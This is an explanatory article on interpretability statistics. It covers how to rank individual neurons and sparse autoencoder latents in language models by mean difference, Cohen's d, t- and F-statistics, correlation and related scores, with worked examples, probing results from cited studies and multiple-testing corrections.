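# Ranking neurons one at a time by mean difference, correlation and mutual information

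## Neurons, labelled data and the keep-the-top-k procedure

Neuron ranking is a family of simple statistical methods for finding which neurons in a language model carry information about a concept, such as whether a passage is in French, whether a word is a verb or whether an answer is false. The researcher gathers examples that have the concept (the positive class) and examples that lack it (the negative class), records every neuron's output on them, and scores each neuron by how differently it behaves on the two classes. The researcher then keeps the k highest-scoring neurons. Scoring each neuron independently makes the method fast enough for models with a million neurons, but it also causes most of the method's omissions.

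### What a neuron is

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer of the model reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer), works on each token separately. A first matrix turns the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, a non-linear function $\sigma$ acts on each number in that list by itself, and a second matrix maps the list back to the width of the stream:

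$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, h + b), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{out}}\, a + b'$$

Here $h$ is the normalised stream vector for one token. A neuron is one element of $a$, the list of values right after the non-linearity, and its activation is its value on a given token. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses "neuron" only in this sense. It studies seven models from Pythia, an open series from the research group EleutherAI. Pythia 410M has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 in total, and Pythia 6.9B has 524,288.

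Most current open models, including the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, use gated MLPs. The activation of a gated neuron is a product, $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, where $g_i$ and $u_i$ come from two separate matrices applied to the same input. Because $u_i$ can have either sign, a gated neuron can output a large negative number. A Pythia neuron cannot, because its GELU non-linearity never goes below about −0.17. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show that at high activation each sign corresponds to its own input direction, and they count every gated neuron as two features. If a neuron goes strongly positive on one concept and strongly negative on an unrelated one, a score that averages over both can hide either response.

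Some studies use "neuron" differently. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) ranks the 768 dimensions of the word representations in multilingual BERT, an older text-encoding model. These are dimensions of the residual stream, not activations taken straight after an MLP's non-linearity. Other studies score the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to re-express a model's activations as a few active units out of a much larger set. The scores are computed the same way for MLP neurons, residual-stream dimensions and SAE latents, but a result about one kind of unit need not hold for another.

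### Why one neuron might carry a concept

A concept could just as well be represented by a combination of hundreds of neurons, so we need a reason to expect individual neurons to represent concepts. The argument for this starts from the non-linearity.

The rest of the model reads from and writes to the residual stream through matrices. If we applied the same rotation to every stream vector and adjusted the matrices to match, the model would compute essentially what it did before. A single dimension of the stream, such as dimension 300, is therefore no more special than any other direction, apart from quirks that the training algorithm may introduce.

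The same trick fails inside the MLP. Let $\sigma$ be ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Applied to the vector (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). Now rotate the vector by 45 degrees first, to (√2, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A space like this, where the choice of axes affects the computation, has a privileged basis. Two concepts on separate neurons can vary independently, each through its own non-linearity, while two that share a neuron can interfere. Training therefore has some tendency to line concepts up with neurons, but does not guarantee it.

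Gurnee and colleagues compared single neurons with random directions in early layers of Pythia 1B, on the task of recognising compound terms such as "social security". The 50 best neurons in a layer predicted better than the 50 best directions obtained by multiplying the same activations by a random matrix, though they note that the task was easy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper comparison, using Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. They looked for the smallest set of units that preserves the model's behaviour when every other unit is fixed at its average. The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output dimensions. The two kinds of unit are related only by multiplication by $W_{\text{out}}$, so the difference in size must come from the choice of axes.

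Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they activate on several unrelated things. One neuron in layer 1 of Pythia 70M activates on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other phrases. It will score well for "prime factors" on any dataset that leaves out the other phrases.

### From labelled text to k neurons

The search for language neurons by Gurnee and colleagues is a convenient example. They used 28,084 passages of 512 tokens each, taken from the proceedings of the European Parliament in nine languages. The language of each passage was already known, so no extra labelling was needed. For French, the French passages form the positive class and all the others the negative class, so about one example in nine is positive. Other concepts need labels on single tokens, such as whether a token is a verb, or on the last token of a phrase. The choice of negative examples has a large effect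 on which neurons rank highest.

Next the researcher runs the model over the text and saves the activations. For one layer this gives a table with one row per example and one column per neuron.

When a label applies to a whole passage, the neuron's 512 activations must be reduced to one value for the table, usually their average or maximum over the span. The two can rank neurons differently. Suppose one neuron outputs 6 on a single token of the passage and 0 everywhere else, while another outputs 1 on every token. The maximum puts the first ahead, 6 to 1, but the average puts the second ahead, 1 to about 0.01. Averaging suits concepts that hold throughout a passage, such as its language, and the maximum suits things that happen at one point in it. Both discard information. Gurnee and colleagues point out that, after averaging, a neuron for French nouns looks much like a neuron for French.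 Irrelevant tokens also affect the average, so for source code they dropped the first 50 tokens of each file to exclude licence text and other boilerplate. Antverg and Belinkov average on a smaller scale, over the pieces of any word that the model splits into several tokens.

The researcher then computes a filter score for each neuron, a single number based on that neuron's column and the labels. The simplest score is the mean difference, the neuron's average activation on the positive class minus its average on the negative class. Correlation, AUROC and mutual information are alternatives. The researcher sorts the neurons by score and keeps the top k, either within one layer or across the whole model.

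The scores determine which k neurons to keep but not how to combine them, so the next step is to fit a small classifier, usually logistic regression, on the activations of those neurons alone. The result is a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that uses at most k neurons. With k = 1, it is a threshold on one neuron.

The last step is a test on examples used in neither the scoring nor the fitting. Both exclusions matter. Suppose someone scores all 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B on ten positive and ten negative examples, and no neuron is related to the label. Each neuron still has a 1 in 184,756 chance of ranking all ten positives above all ten negatives (184,756 is the number of ways to choose ten examples from twenty). On average, about two neurons would therefore look perfect by chance, and only fresh examples would show that they are unrelated to the label.

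A held-out result also needs a baseline, and random neurons make a good one. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a study of detecting factual hallucinations (confident false answers) from MLP neurons, drew 250 random sets for each budget, each with the same number of neurons per layer as the selected set. The selected neurons beat the average random set up to a budget of 64 on a Mistral model and, by a slight margin, up to 128 on a Llama model. At larger budgets the choice of neurons hardly mattered, which fits a signal spread thinly over many neurons.

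### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is a poor measure when positives are rare. A probe that answers "not French" every time is right on 89% of the passages above. Most comparisons of sparse probes therefore use F1, which combines two other quantities. Precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true positives that it finds. With TP, FP and FN for the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

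$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the test set has 1,000 passages, 110 of them French, and the probe labels 120 as French, 99 of them correctly. Its precision is 99/120 = 0.825, its recall is 99/110 = 0.90, and its F1 is 0.86. The probe that never predicts French has a recall of zero, so its F1 is also zero.

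For a single neuron, precision and recall are worth reading separately. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. In Pythia 6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that activates on every passive verb but also on the prepositions next to them. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something narrower than the label. Another neuron in the same model, found when probing for verbs in general, activates on most verbs but not passive ones. A middling F1 can therefore mean that the neuron responds consistently to a category that differs from the label.

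### Why nobody tries every subset

Keeping the top k of a sorted list is a shortcut. The direct way to find the best k neurons would be to fit a probe on every possible set of k and see which one predicts best. For one layer of Pythia 410M, with 4,096 neurons, single neurons need 4,096 fits and pairs need 8,386,560. Triples need 11.4 billion. For k = 8 the count is

$$\binom{4096}{8} = \frac{4096 \times 4095 \times \cdots \times 4089}{8!} \approx 1.95 \times 10^{24}$$

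and a computer that fitted a million probes a second would take about 60 billion years. The general problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known algorithm escapes this kind of growth in the worst case. Exact methods that rule out many subsets without trying them do exist, and Gurnee and colleagues used one for small k, after a cheap score had cut the candidates down to a short list.

Ranking neurons also forces the selected sets to be nested, so the top 8 always contains the top 2, which contains the top 1. The best pair of neurons may not include the best single neuron, in which case no single ranking can give the best set at both sizes.

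The same difficulty came up in other fields long before anyone probed language models. In *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) consider problems with tens of thousands of variables and few examples, such as the analysis of gene activity, and sort the ways of choosing variables into three families.

Filters choose variables before any predictor is trained. The simplest filters rank variables by their individual scores, though others evaluate sets of variables. For the layer above, this ranking requires computing 4,096 scores and sorting them once.

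Wrappers treat a learning algorithm as a black box and score a subset of variables by how well the algorithm predicts using only that subset. There are too many subsets to try them all, so wrappers search among them. One such search, forward selection, starts with no variables and at each step adds the one that most improves prediction when combined with those already chosen. Choosing 8 of 4,096 neurons this way takes 32,740 fits, which is feasible for one concept in one layer but slow for hundreds of concepts across dozens of layers.

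Embedded methods select neurons while fitting the model. The common example is logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight and drives most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with non-zero weights are selected. This takes only one fit, but that fit includes all the neurons at once.

Only the filter ignores how neurons relate to each other. Guyon and Elisseeff see a statistical benefit in this, as well as speed. A search through many subsets on few examples can settle on one that fits by luck, and ranking has far fewer opportunities to do so. Ranking introduces bias but may have considerably less variance. Under certain independence assumptions, it is optimal for a given predictor.

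### Predicting the label, or listing the neurons involved

People rank neurons for two purposes, and a ranking that suits one may not suit the other. The first is to predict with few neurons, as in a monitor that flags false answers using little compute. The second is to list the neurons related to the concept, for someone who wants to study them or switch them off. If two neurons are near-copies, a predictor needs only one of them, but the list should include both. Guyon and Elisseeff make the same distinction between variables that are useful for building a predictor and all the variables that are relevant. The most relevant variables usually make a suboptimal predictor when they repeat one another, and a compact, useful set may leave out many relevant ones. Their example of the second purpose is the search for drug leads, where a ranking picks out genes that differ between healthy and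 ill patients, and each gene is a candidate in its own right.

A small set of neurons can predict a behaviour well and still leave out others that carry a similar signal. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the claim that a handful of MLP neurons accounts for hallucination. In Gemma 3 4B, on biomedical questions, L1-penalised regression kept 8 of the 348,160 neurons, and these separated false from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.974 (the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one). But each of the 8 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the set, and refitting on resampled data gave sets that only partly overlapped. An L1 penalty tends to keep one member of a correlated group more or less arbitrarily, whereas scoring neurons individually tends to keep them all. Individual scoring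 is therefore better suited to listing the relevant neurons, but it tends to keep more than a predictor needs.

Neurons that predict a concept well may not be about that concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski probed for 1,500 two-word phrases, in experiments that included Qwen 3 4B, and the neurons reached a mean AUC of 0.988. But the text that most strongly activated each selected neuron contained the target phrase in close to 0% of cases. The figure was 75.6% for transcoder features, which are the units of a sparse network trained to imitate the MLP layer.

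## Mean difference, correlation and Fisher score

### The mean difference

The simplest filter score compares two averages. Write $x_{ij}$ for the activation of neuron $j$ on example $i$, and suppose the dataset has $n_+$ positive examples and $n_-$ negative ones, $n$ in all. The mean difference of neuron $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = \mu_j^+ - \mu_j^-, \qquad \mu_j^+ = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{pos}} x_{ij}, \qquad \mu_j^- = \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{neg}} x_{ij}$$

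A positive value means that the neuron's activation is higher, on average, when the concept is present, and a negative value means that it is lower. Sorting by the signed value finds only the neurons that go up on the concept and can miss useful ones that go down, so most studies sort by the absolute value. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for single SAE latents in Gemma-2-9B that identify male historical figures. The best one activates on references to women and reached an AUROC of 0.89. A latent like that has a negative mean difference, so a signed ranking would put it near the bottom.

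Many labels have more than two values. A noun can be in any of several grammatical cases, for instance, and the score then has to combine several class means. Antverg and Belinkov add up the absolute differences over all pairs of values:

$$r_j = \sum_{z,\,z'} \left| q_j(z) - q_j(z') \right|$$

Here $q_j(z)$ is the average activation of neuron $j$ over the words whose label is $z$. The ranking is called Probeless because it needs no trained classifier. With two label values, it orders neurons the same way as the absolute mean difference.

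With three label values, the sum is proportional to the gap between the highest and lowest class means. A neuron with class means 0, 0 and 3 therefore ties with one whose means are 0, 1.5 and 3, although only the first singles out one class. With more values, the formula favours neurons that split the values into large groups. Among nine languages, a neuron that outputs 1 on French and 0 on the rest differs across 8 pairs of languages, so it scores 8 (counting each pair once). A neuron that outputs 1 on four languages and 0 on the other five differs across 20 pairs and scores 20. Scoring French against everything else, as Gurnee and colleagues did, is a better way to find the neuron for French. Probeless also weights every class mean equally, however few words it averages over, so noise from a rare class counts in full.

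### The first step of a linear classifier

The mean difference has an exact meaning in terms of a classifier fitted to all the neurons at once. Logistic regression gives each example a score $s_i = b + \sum_j w_j x_{ij}$, with one weight per neuron and an intercept $b$, and turns it into a probability $P_i = 1/(1+e^{-s_i})$ that the example is positive. Fitting means choosing the weights that minimise the logistic loss,

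$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[ y_i \log P_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-P_i) \right]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The slope of this loss with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (P_i - y_i)\, x_{ij}$$

Now set every weight to zero and fit only the intercept. The classifier can then do no better than give every example the same probability, the share of positives $p = n_+/n$. Each positive example contributes $(p-1)x_{ij}$ to the sum and each negative example contributes $p\,x_{ij}$, so

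$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{n}\left[(p-1)\,n_+\mu_j^+ + p\,n_-\mu_j^-\right] = -p(1-p)\,\Delta_j$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for all neurons, so the absolute mean difference ranks them by how fast the loss initially falls as each neuron's weight moves away from zero, with all other neurons' weights at zero.

This links the filter to L1-penalised regression, which minimises $L + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$ with penalty strength $\lambda$. Moving one weight away from zero by a small amount $\varepsilon$ adds $\lambda\varepsilon$ to the penalty and reduces the loss by $p(1-p)|\Delta_j|\varepsilon$. All the weights therefore stay at zero as long as $\lambda$ exceeds $p(1-p)|\Delta_j|$ for every neuron. As $\lambda$ decreases, the first neuron to receive a nonzero weight is the one with the largest absolute mean difference, so on raw activations the two methods always agree on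 the first neuron.

The filter and the regression can disagree from the second neuron onwards. Once the first neuron has a weight, the probabilities $P_i$ differ between examples, and the slope for each other neuron depends on the remaining errors $y_i - P_i$. A near-copy of the first neuron still has a large mean difference, so the filter, which never updates its scores, ranks it highly. The regression may pass it over because it can correct little of the remaining error.

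Many people standardise the activations before fitting by dividing each neuron's column by its standard deviation $s_j$ over the whole dataset. The slope at zero then becomes $-p(1-p)\Delta_j/s_j$, so the regression can start with a different neuron. Standardising therefore changes which score the L1 penalty matches.

The mean differences can also be used together as a classifier. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) describes the mass-mean probe, which multiplies each neuron's activation by its mean difference and adds up the results. A variant also multiplies by the inverse of the neurons' covariance matrix, which corrects for differences in scale and for correlations between neurons. Ranking neurons by mean difference picks the largest coefficients of the uncorrected probe.

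### Scale

A mean difference is in the units of the activation, and in a gated MLP those units are arbitrary. For a gated neuron $a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, multiplying the weights that produce $u_i$ by 10 and dividing the neuron's output vector (its column of $W_{\text{out}}$) by 10 leaves the model's computation unchanged but makes the neuron's mean difference ten times larger. Multiplying both by −1 also leaves the model unchanged but reverses the sign of the mean difference. ReLU neurons allow the same rescaling by any positive factor. The GELU neurons of the Pythia models do not allow it exactly, because scaling GELU's input does not scale its output by the same factor, but typical activations can still differ widely between neurons.

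One remedy is to multiply the mean difference by the length of the neuron's output vector. Any rescaling then cancels out, and the product is the size of the neuron's average extra contribution to the residual stream when the concept is present. Most SAEs have output vectors of length one by construction, so a latent's raw mean difference already measures this. The best argument for using raw differences is that a latent with a larger one changes the stream more.

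But a neuron can change the stream a lot and still separate the classes poorly. Suppose neuron A averages 5.0 on the positive class and 4.0 on the negative class, with a standard deviation of 4 within each. Neuron B averages 0.5 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Ranking by mean difference puts A first, with 1.0 against 0.4 for B. If the activations are roughly normal, a threshold halfway between the two means misclassifies about 45% of examples using A and about 2% using B.

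### Few positives

The mean difference is an estimate from a sample, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}(\Delta_j) = \sqrt{\frac{s_+^2}{n_+} + \frac{s_-^2}{n_-}}$$

where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the neuron's standard deviations within the two classes. If both are 2 and there are ten examples of each class, the standard error is 0.89. Raising the number of negatives from ten to ten thousand brings it down to 0.63, and no further supply of negatives can lower it much more. Only extra positives can.

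Tyagi and Heimersheim measured the benefit of those extra negatives with trained probes, many of which used the whole activation vector. On spam detection with Gemma-2-9B, they compared balanced training sets with sets that had 1,750 negatives. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was zero to three decimal places. On an honesty test with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 340 negatives, the corresponding gains were 0.055 and 0.007. Extra negatives are therefore worth using mostly when positives are very scarce.

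Units that rarely activate can rank highly by chance when the sample is small. For example, an SAE latent unrelated to the concept might output 100 on one passage in a thousand and 0 on all the others. Ten positive passages have about a 1% chance of including one that activates it. If they do, the latent's average on the positive class is 10, which could easily exceed the average of the latent that the researcher is looking for. Among 10,000 such latents, about 100 would reach this average by chance.

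### Five scores that give one ranking

Statisticians have several standard ways to remove the dependence on scale. For a two-class label, these methods rank neurons in the same order.

Cohen's d divides the mean difference by the pooled standard deviation $s_p$, an average of the spread within the two classes:

$$d_j = \frac{\Delta_j}{s_p}, \qquad s_p^2 = \frac{(n_+-1)s_+^2 + (n_--1)s_-^2}{n-2}$$

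Neuron A above has $d = 0.25$ and neuron B has $d = 4$. Multiplying a neuron's activations by 10 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 10, so $d$ stays the same.

The t-statistic divides the mean difference by its estimated standard error, on the assumption that both classes have the same variance:

$$t_j = \frac{\Delta_j}{s_p\sqrt{1/n_+ + 1/n_-}} = d_j\sqrt{\frac{n_+ n_-}{n}}$$

The F-statistic comes from the analysis of variance and works for any number of classes $K$. It is the variation between the class means divided by the variation within the classes, with each adjusted for the number of quantities that went into it:

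$$F_j = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_{jc}-\mu_j)^2 / (K-1)}{\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}(x_{ij}-\mu_{jc})^2/(n-K)}$$

Here $c$ runs over the classes, $\mu_{jc}$ is the neuron's average in class $c$ and $\mu_j$ is its average over all the examples. The Fisher score is the same ratio without the two adjustments:

$$\text{Fisher}_j = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_{jc}-\mu_j)^2}{\sum_c n_c\sigma_{jc}^2} = \frac{K-1}{n-K}\,F_j$$

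where $\sigma_{jc}^2$ is the variance within class $c$, computed by dividing by $n_c$. Finally, the point-biserial correlation is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the activations and a label coded as 0 and 1. It works out as

$$r_j = \frac{\Delta_j\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{s_j}$$

where $s_j$ is the standard deviation over all examples, classes mixed together. Up to a constant factor, this is the slope that logistic regression sees at zero weights on standardised activations. An L1 penalty on standardised data therefore starts with the neuron whose correlation with the label is strongest.

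To see why the order is the same, take two classes. The overall mean lies between the two class means. The positive mean is $(1-p)\Delta_j$ above it and the negative mean is $p\Delta_j$ below it. The variation between classes is then

$$n_+(1-p)^2\Delta_j^2 + n_-p^2\Delta_j^2 = n\,p(1-p)\,\Delta_j^2 = \frac{n_+n_-}{n}\Delta_j^2$$

Dividing by $s_p^2$ gives $F_j = t_j^2$. The squared correlation is the share of the total variation that lies between the classes, and the total is the sum of the two parts, so

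$$r_j^2 = \frac{F_j}{F_j + n - 2}$$

This expression increases with $F_j$. Because $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the same for every neuron in a dataset, $|d|$, $|t|$, $|r|$, $F$ and the Fisher score are all increasing functions of one another and produce identical top-k lists. An experiment that compares a t-test, analysis of variance and correlation on a two-class label is therefore comparing identical rankings, unless the implementations treat the data differently.

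The scores do differ in what their values mean. Suppose a neuron averages 2.0 on French passages and 0.5 on others, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and that 11% of the passages are French:

| Score | 1,000 passages | 100,000 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cohen's d | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| t-statistic | 14.8 | 148 |
| F-statistic | 220 | 22,028 |
| Fisher score | 0.221 | 0.220 |
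| Correlation | 0.425 | 0.425 |

The t- and F-statistics grow with the amount of data because they measure how certain it is that the means differ. The other scores measure how large the difference is, so they settle at a fixed value as the data grows.

Correlation depends on the share of positives. A neuron with $d = 1$ has a correlation of about 0.45 when half the examples are positive, 0.30 when one in nine is, and 0.10 when one in a hundred is. A neuron can therefore separate the classes quite well and still have a correlation of only 0.10 with a rare concept. Cohen's d is better for comparing neurons across concepts that differ in frequency.

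There is also a theoretical reason to rank by $|d|$. Suppose that within each class the neurons are independent and normally distributed, and that each has the same variance in both classes. The best linear classifier on a set $S$ of neurons then separates the classes by a combined distance $D$, measured in standard deviations, with

$$D^2 = \sum_{j \in S} d_j^2$$

Under the independence assumption, each neuron adds its own $d^2$, so the best set of $k$ neurons is the top $k$ by $|d|$. Ranking by raw mean difference is guaranteed to find this set only if all the neurons have equal variance. The independence assumption is doubtful because neurons in the same layer read the same residual stream and often respond to related things.

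### Unequal variances

The equivalence depends on pooling the variance. Welch's t-statistic does not pool. It divides the mean difference by the standard error from the previous formula, with a separate variance for each class:

$$t^{W}_j = \frac{\Delta_j}{\sqrt{s_+^2/n_+ + s_-^2/n_-}}$$

Welch's t equals the pooled t when the two classes are the same size, even if their variances differ. The two statistics can rank neurons differently only when both the class sizes and the variances differ. This is usually the case for a rare concept and a sparse unit, and the gap between the statistics can then be very large.

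With few positives, many negatives and sparse activations, Welch's t is a safer default than Cohen's d or the pooled t. Suppose there are ten positive examples and a thousand negatives, and an SAE latent outputs some value $v$ on one positive and zero on every other example. Its mean difference is $0.1v$, but the zeros on the negatives reduce the pooled standard deviation to $0.03v$, so Cohen's d is 3.3 and the pooled t is 10.5, whatever the size of $v$. A second unit that responds to most of the positives, with a mean difference of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, has a d of 1.5 and a pooled t of 4.7. Both pooled scores therefore rank the latent that fired once above the unit with the consistent response. Welch's t ranks them in the sensible order, with 1.0 for the latent and 4.7 for the second unit.

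The signal-to-noise ratio, a score long in use for gene-expression data, adds the two standard deviations instead of combining their squares:

$$\text{SNR}_j = \frac{\mu_j^+-\mu_j^-}{s_+ + s_-}$$

The signal-to-noise ratio can rank neurons differently from the t-statistic even when the classes are balanced. Suppose one neuron has a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, and another has a standard deviation of 1.41 on positives and 0 on negatives. If their mean differences are equal, so are their t-statistics, pooled or Welch, but the second neuron's signal-to-noise ratio is 41% higher. This may be useful when looking for a neuron that stays silent unless the concept is present.

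Scores with a variance in the denominator also need a rule for neurons whose activations barely vary. A neuron that outputs the same value on every example has a score of zero divided by zero. A neuron that varies by a ten-thousandth can get a very large score from a difference too small to affect anything downstream. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the denominator, or to drop neurons that are active on fewer than some minimum number of examples. Either rule can change which neurons rank highest, so the description of the method should include it.

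### Labels that are numbers

Some concepts are quantities, such as the year an event took place or how positive a review is. Without classes, there is no mean difference to compute, but correlation still applies. The Pearson correlation is the covariance of the neuron's activation and the label, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Its square is the share of the label's variance that a straight-line fit on that neuron alone explains.

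The Spearman correlation replaces each activation and each label by its rank in the dataset and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It is 1 whenever the activation always rises with the label, even if the relation is curved, and outliers affect it much less than they affect the Pearson correlation. Suppose five reviews have ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a neuron outputs 50, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on them. The neuron follows the rating perfectly on the last four reviews but spikes on the first for some other reason. Because of that spike, the Pearson correlation is −0.67, which suggests that the activation falls strongly as the rating rises, while the Spearman correlation is 0.

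Spikes like this are common in neurons and SAE latents, which favors Spearman. But ranks discard information about size, and if a latent is silent on 95% of the examples, those examples all get the same rank. The score then depends much more on whether the latent fires than on how strongly. Both correlations also miss neurons that respond to the middle of a range. If a dataset is spread evenly over the twentieth century, a neuron that activates only on events from the 1950s will have a correlation close to zero with the year.

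### Raw or normalised selection of SAE latents

In recent work on SAEs, the choice of scale matters in practice because an SAE has tens of thousands of latents and researchers usually keep only a few. For each of 113 classification tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the text through Gemma-2-9B and an SAE, took the latents' values on the last token, kept the k latents with the largest raw absolute mean difference on the training examples, and fitted an L1-penalized logistic regression on them. On average, the probes improved as k grew. The researchers used k = 16 when they wanted a probe that a person could inspect, and k = 128 for performance.

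One of their tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" using an SAE with about 131,000 latents. Among the eight latents with the largest mean differences, one separated the classes perfectly, with a validation AUROC of 1.0. Five of the other seven reached only 0.67 to 0.75, and the automatic description of one of those five was about laboratory equipment. This fits the worry that raw selection favours latents with large activations over discriminating ones. It does not prove it, because the list includes only the latents with the largest raw differences, and the SAE may have had no better ones.

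Tyagi and Heimersheim worry that, because the latents of an SAE need not share a scale, the raw rule might favour a latent with large activations that discriminates poorly over one with smaller activations that discriminates well. They still used the raw rule because they kept 1,024 latents and, by their account, Kantamneni and colleagues had found normalised selection better only below about k = 32. But the February 2025 version of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes only the raw rule, and gives no normalised results to compare with its results on the effect of k. The threshold of 32 therefore rests on a second-hand report and should not be treated as a measured constant.

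The direction of the claim is still plausible. When k is 1, the ranking has to put the right latent first. For Gemma-2-9B, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept 1,024 of an SAE's 16,384 latents, or one in sixteen. An informative latent with small activations has a good chance of making a list that long, and the probe can then give it a large weight. Scale still matters somewhat, because an L1 penalty penalizes large weights, and a latent with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same effect as one with large activations.

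Normalising has costs too, which depend on the divisor. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest dividing by each latent's mean activation. For a latent that is silent on every negative example, the mean over the whole dataset is $p\mu_j^+$, so the normalised score is

$$\frac{\mu_j^+ - 0}{p\,\mu_j^+} = \frac{1}{p}$$

This is the maximum score, and a latent that fires on just one positive gets the same score as a latent that fires on all of them. Without a minimum firing rate, latents that fired once can fill the top of the list. Cohen's d has a milder form of the same problem, as the example with ten positives showed.

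A more drastic way to remove scale is to replace each latent's value with 1 if it passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The mean difference is then the difference between the latent's firing rates in the two classes. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this with a threshold of 1, using each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a prompt, and their probes did worse than with the original values. The strength of an activation is therefore useful, at least to the probe trained after selection.

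The choice of ranking method matters least when one unit clearly stands out. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports a search for single latents that detect the first letter of a word, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. The researchers picked latents in two ways: by the largest positive weight in an L1-penalised probe, and by how closely a latent's input direction matched that of an ordinary logistic-regression probe. The two methods gave nearly identical results. In most cases one latent was an obvious match, and the researchers expected any reasonable method to find it. Neither method was a filter score, and spelling is an unusually clean concept, so the agreement is weak evidence about filter scores or about vague or spread-out concepts such as honesty.

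For harder concepts, a workable compromise is to make a generous shortlist by raw mean difference and then rank it with a better score. To find the single best latent for each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues took the top 128 by raw difference, fitted a one-latent probe on each, and kept the most accurate. Gurnee and colleagues also used the mean difference, which takes little compute, to shorten their list of candidates. A shortlist of 128 can still leave out a neuron with small activations, but this is less likely than when only the top neuron is kept. Adding the top 128 by Cohen's d takes almost no extra compute, since both scores need only each neuron's mean and variance in each class.

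### Half a million tests at once

A t-statistic comes with a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the neuron's true averages in the two classes were equal. Researchers usually call a p-value below 0.05 significant. If none of the 524,288 neurons in Pythia 6.9B had any relation to the label, about 26,000 (5%) would still pass that threshold.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 524,288 neurons, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about $10^{-7}$, which in a large sample means an absolute t above roughly 5.3. Any neuron that passes is very unlikely to be a fluke, but in small datasets the rule discards many real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $i$ at which the p-value is below $0.05 \times i/524{,}288$,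 and keeps every neuron up to that position. To keep 5,000 neurons, the 5,000th p-value would have to be below about 0.0005. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the neurons kept should be false positives, on average.

Both corrections rely on p-values that are accurate far out in the tails, but these may be inaccurate when activations have rare spikes and the sample is small. A permutation test doesn't need this accuracy. The researcher shuffles the labels, recomputes every neuron's score and records the largest, then repeats this perhaps a thousand times. A score from the original labels is significant at the 5% level for the whole model if it exceeds 95% of those maxima. The test accounts for any correlation between neurons, and it is practical because the scores take little compute.

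With large datasets, on the other hand, even tiny differences become significant. For two classes of $m$ examples each, $t = d\sqrt{m/2}$, so a neuron with $d = 0.01$ and a million tokens per class has a t of about 7, which is above even the Bonferroni threshold. Yet if its activations were normally distributed, a random positive token would activate that neuron more than a random negative one only 50.3% of the time. Since every neuron depends on the input in some way, hardly any will have exactly equal averages on two different bodies of text, so nearly all neurons become significant given enough tokens.

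Counting tokens as independent examples makes this worse. The European Parliament passages of Gurnee and colleagues, at 512 tokens each, come to 14.4 million tokens, but tokens from one passage share a topic, a speaker and a style. If the activations of two tokens in the same passage have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the class averages is larger than the formula for independent tokens implies by a factor of

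$$1 + (512-1)\rho$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the factor is 52, and a t-statistic that treats the tokens as independent is about seven times too large. Averaging each passage into one row avoids the problem for labels that apply to whole passages. For labels on single tokens, a permutation test can shuffle the labels in blocks, keeping each passage's labels together.

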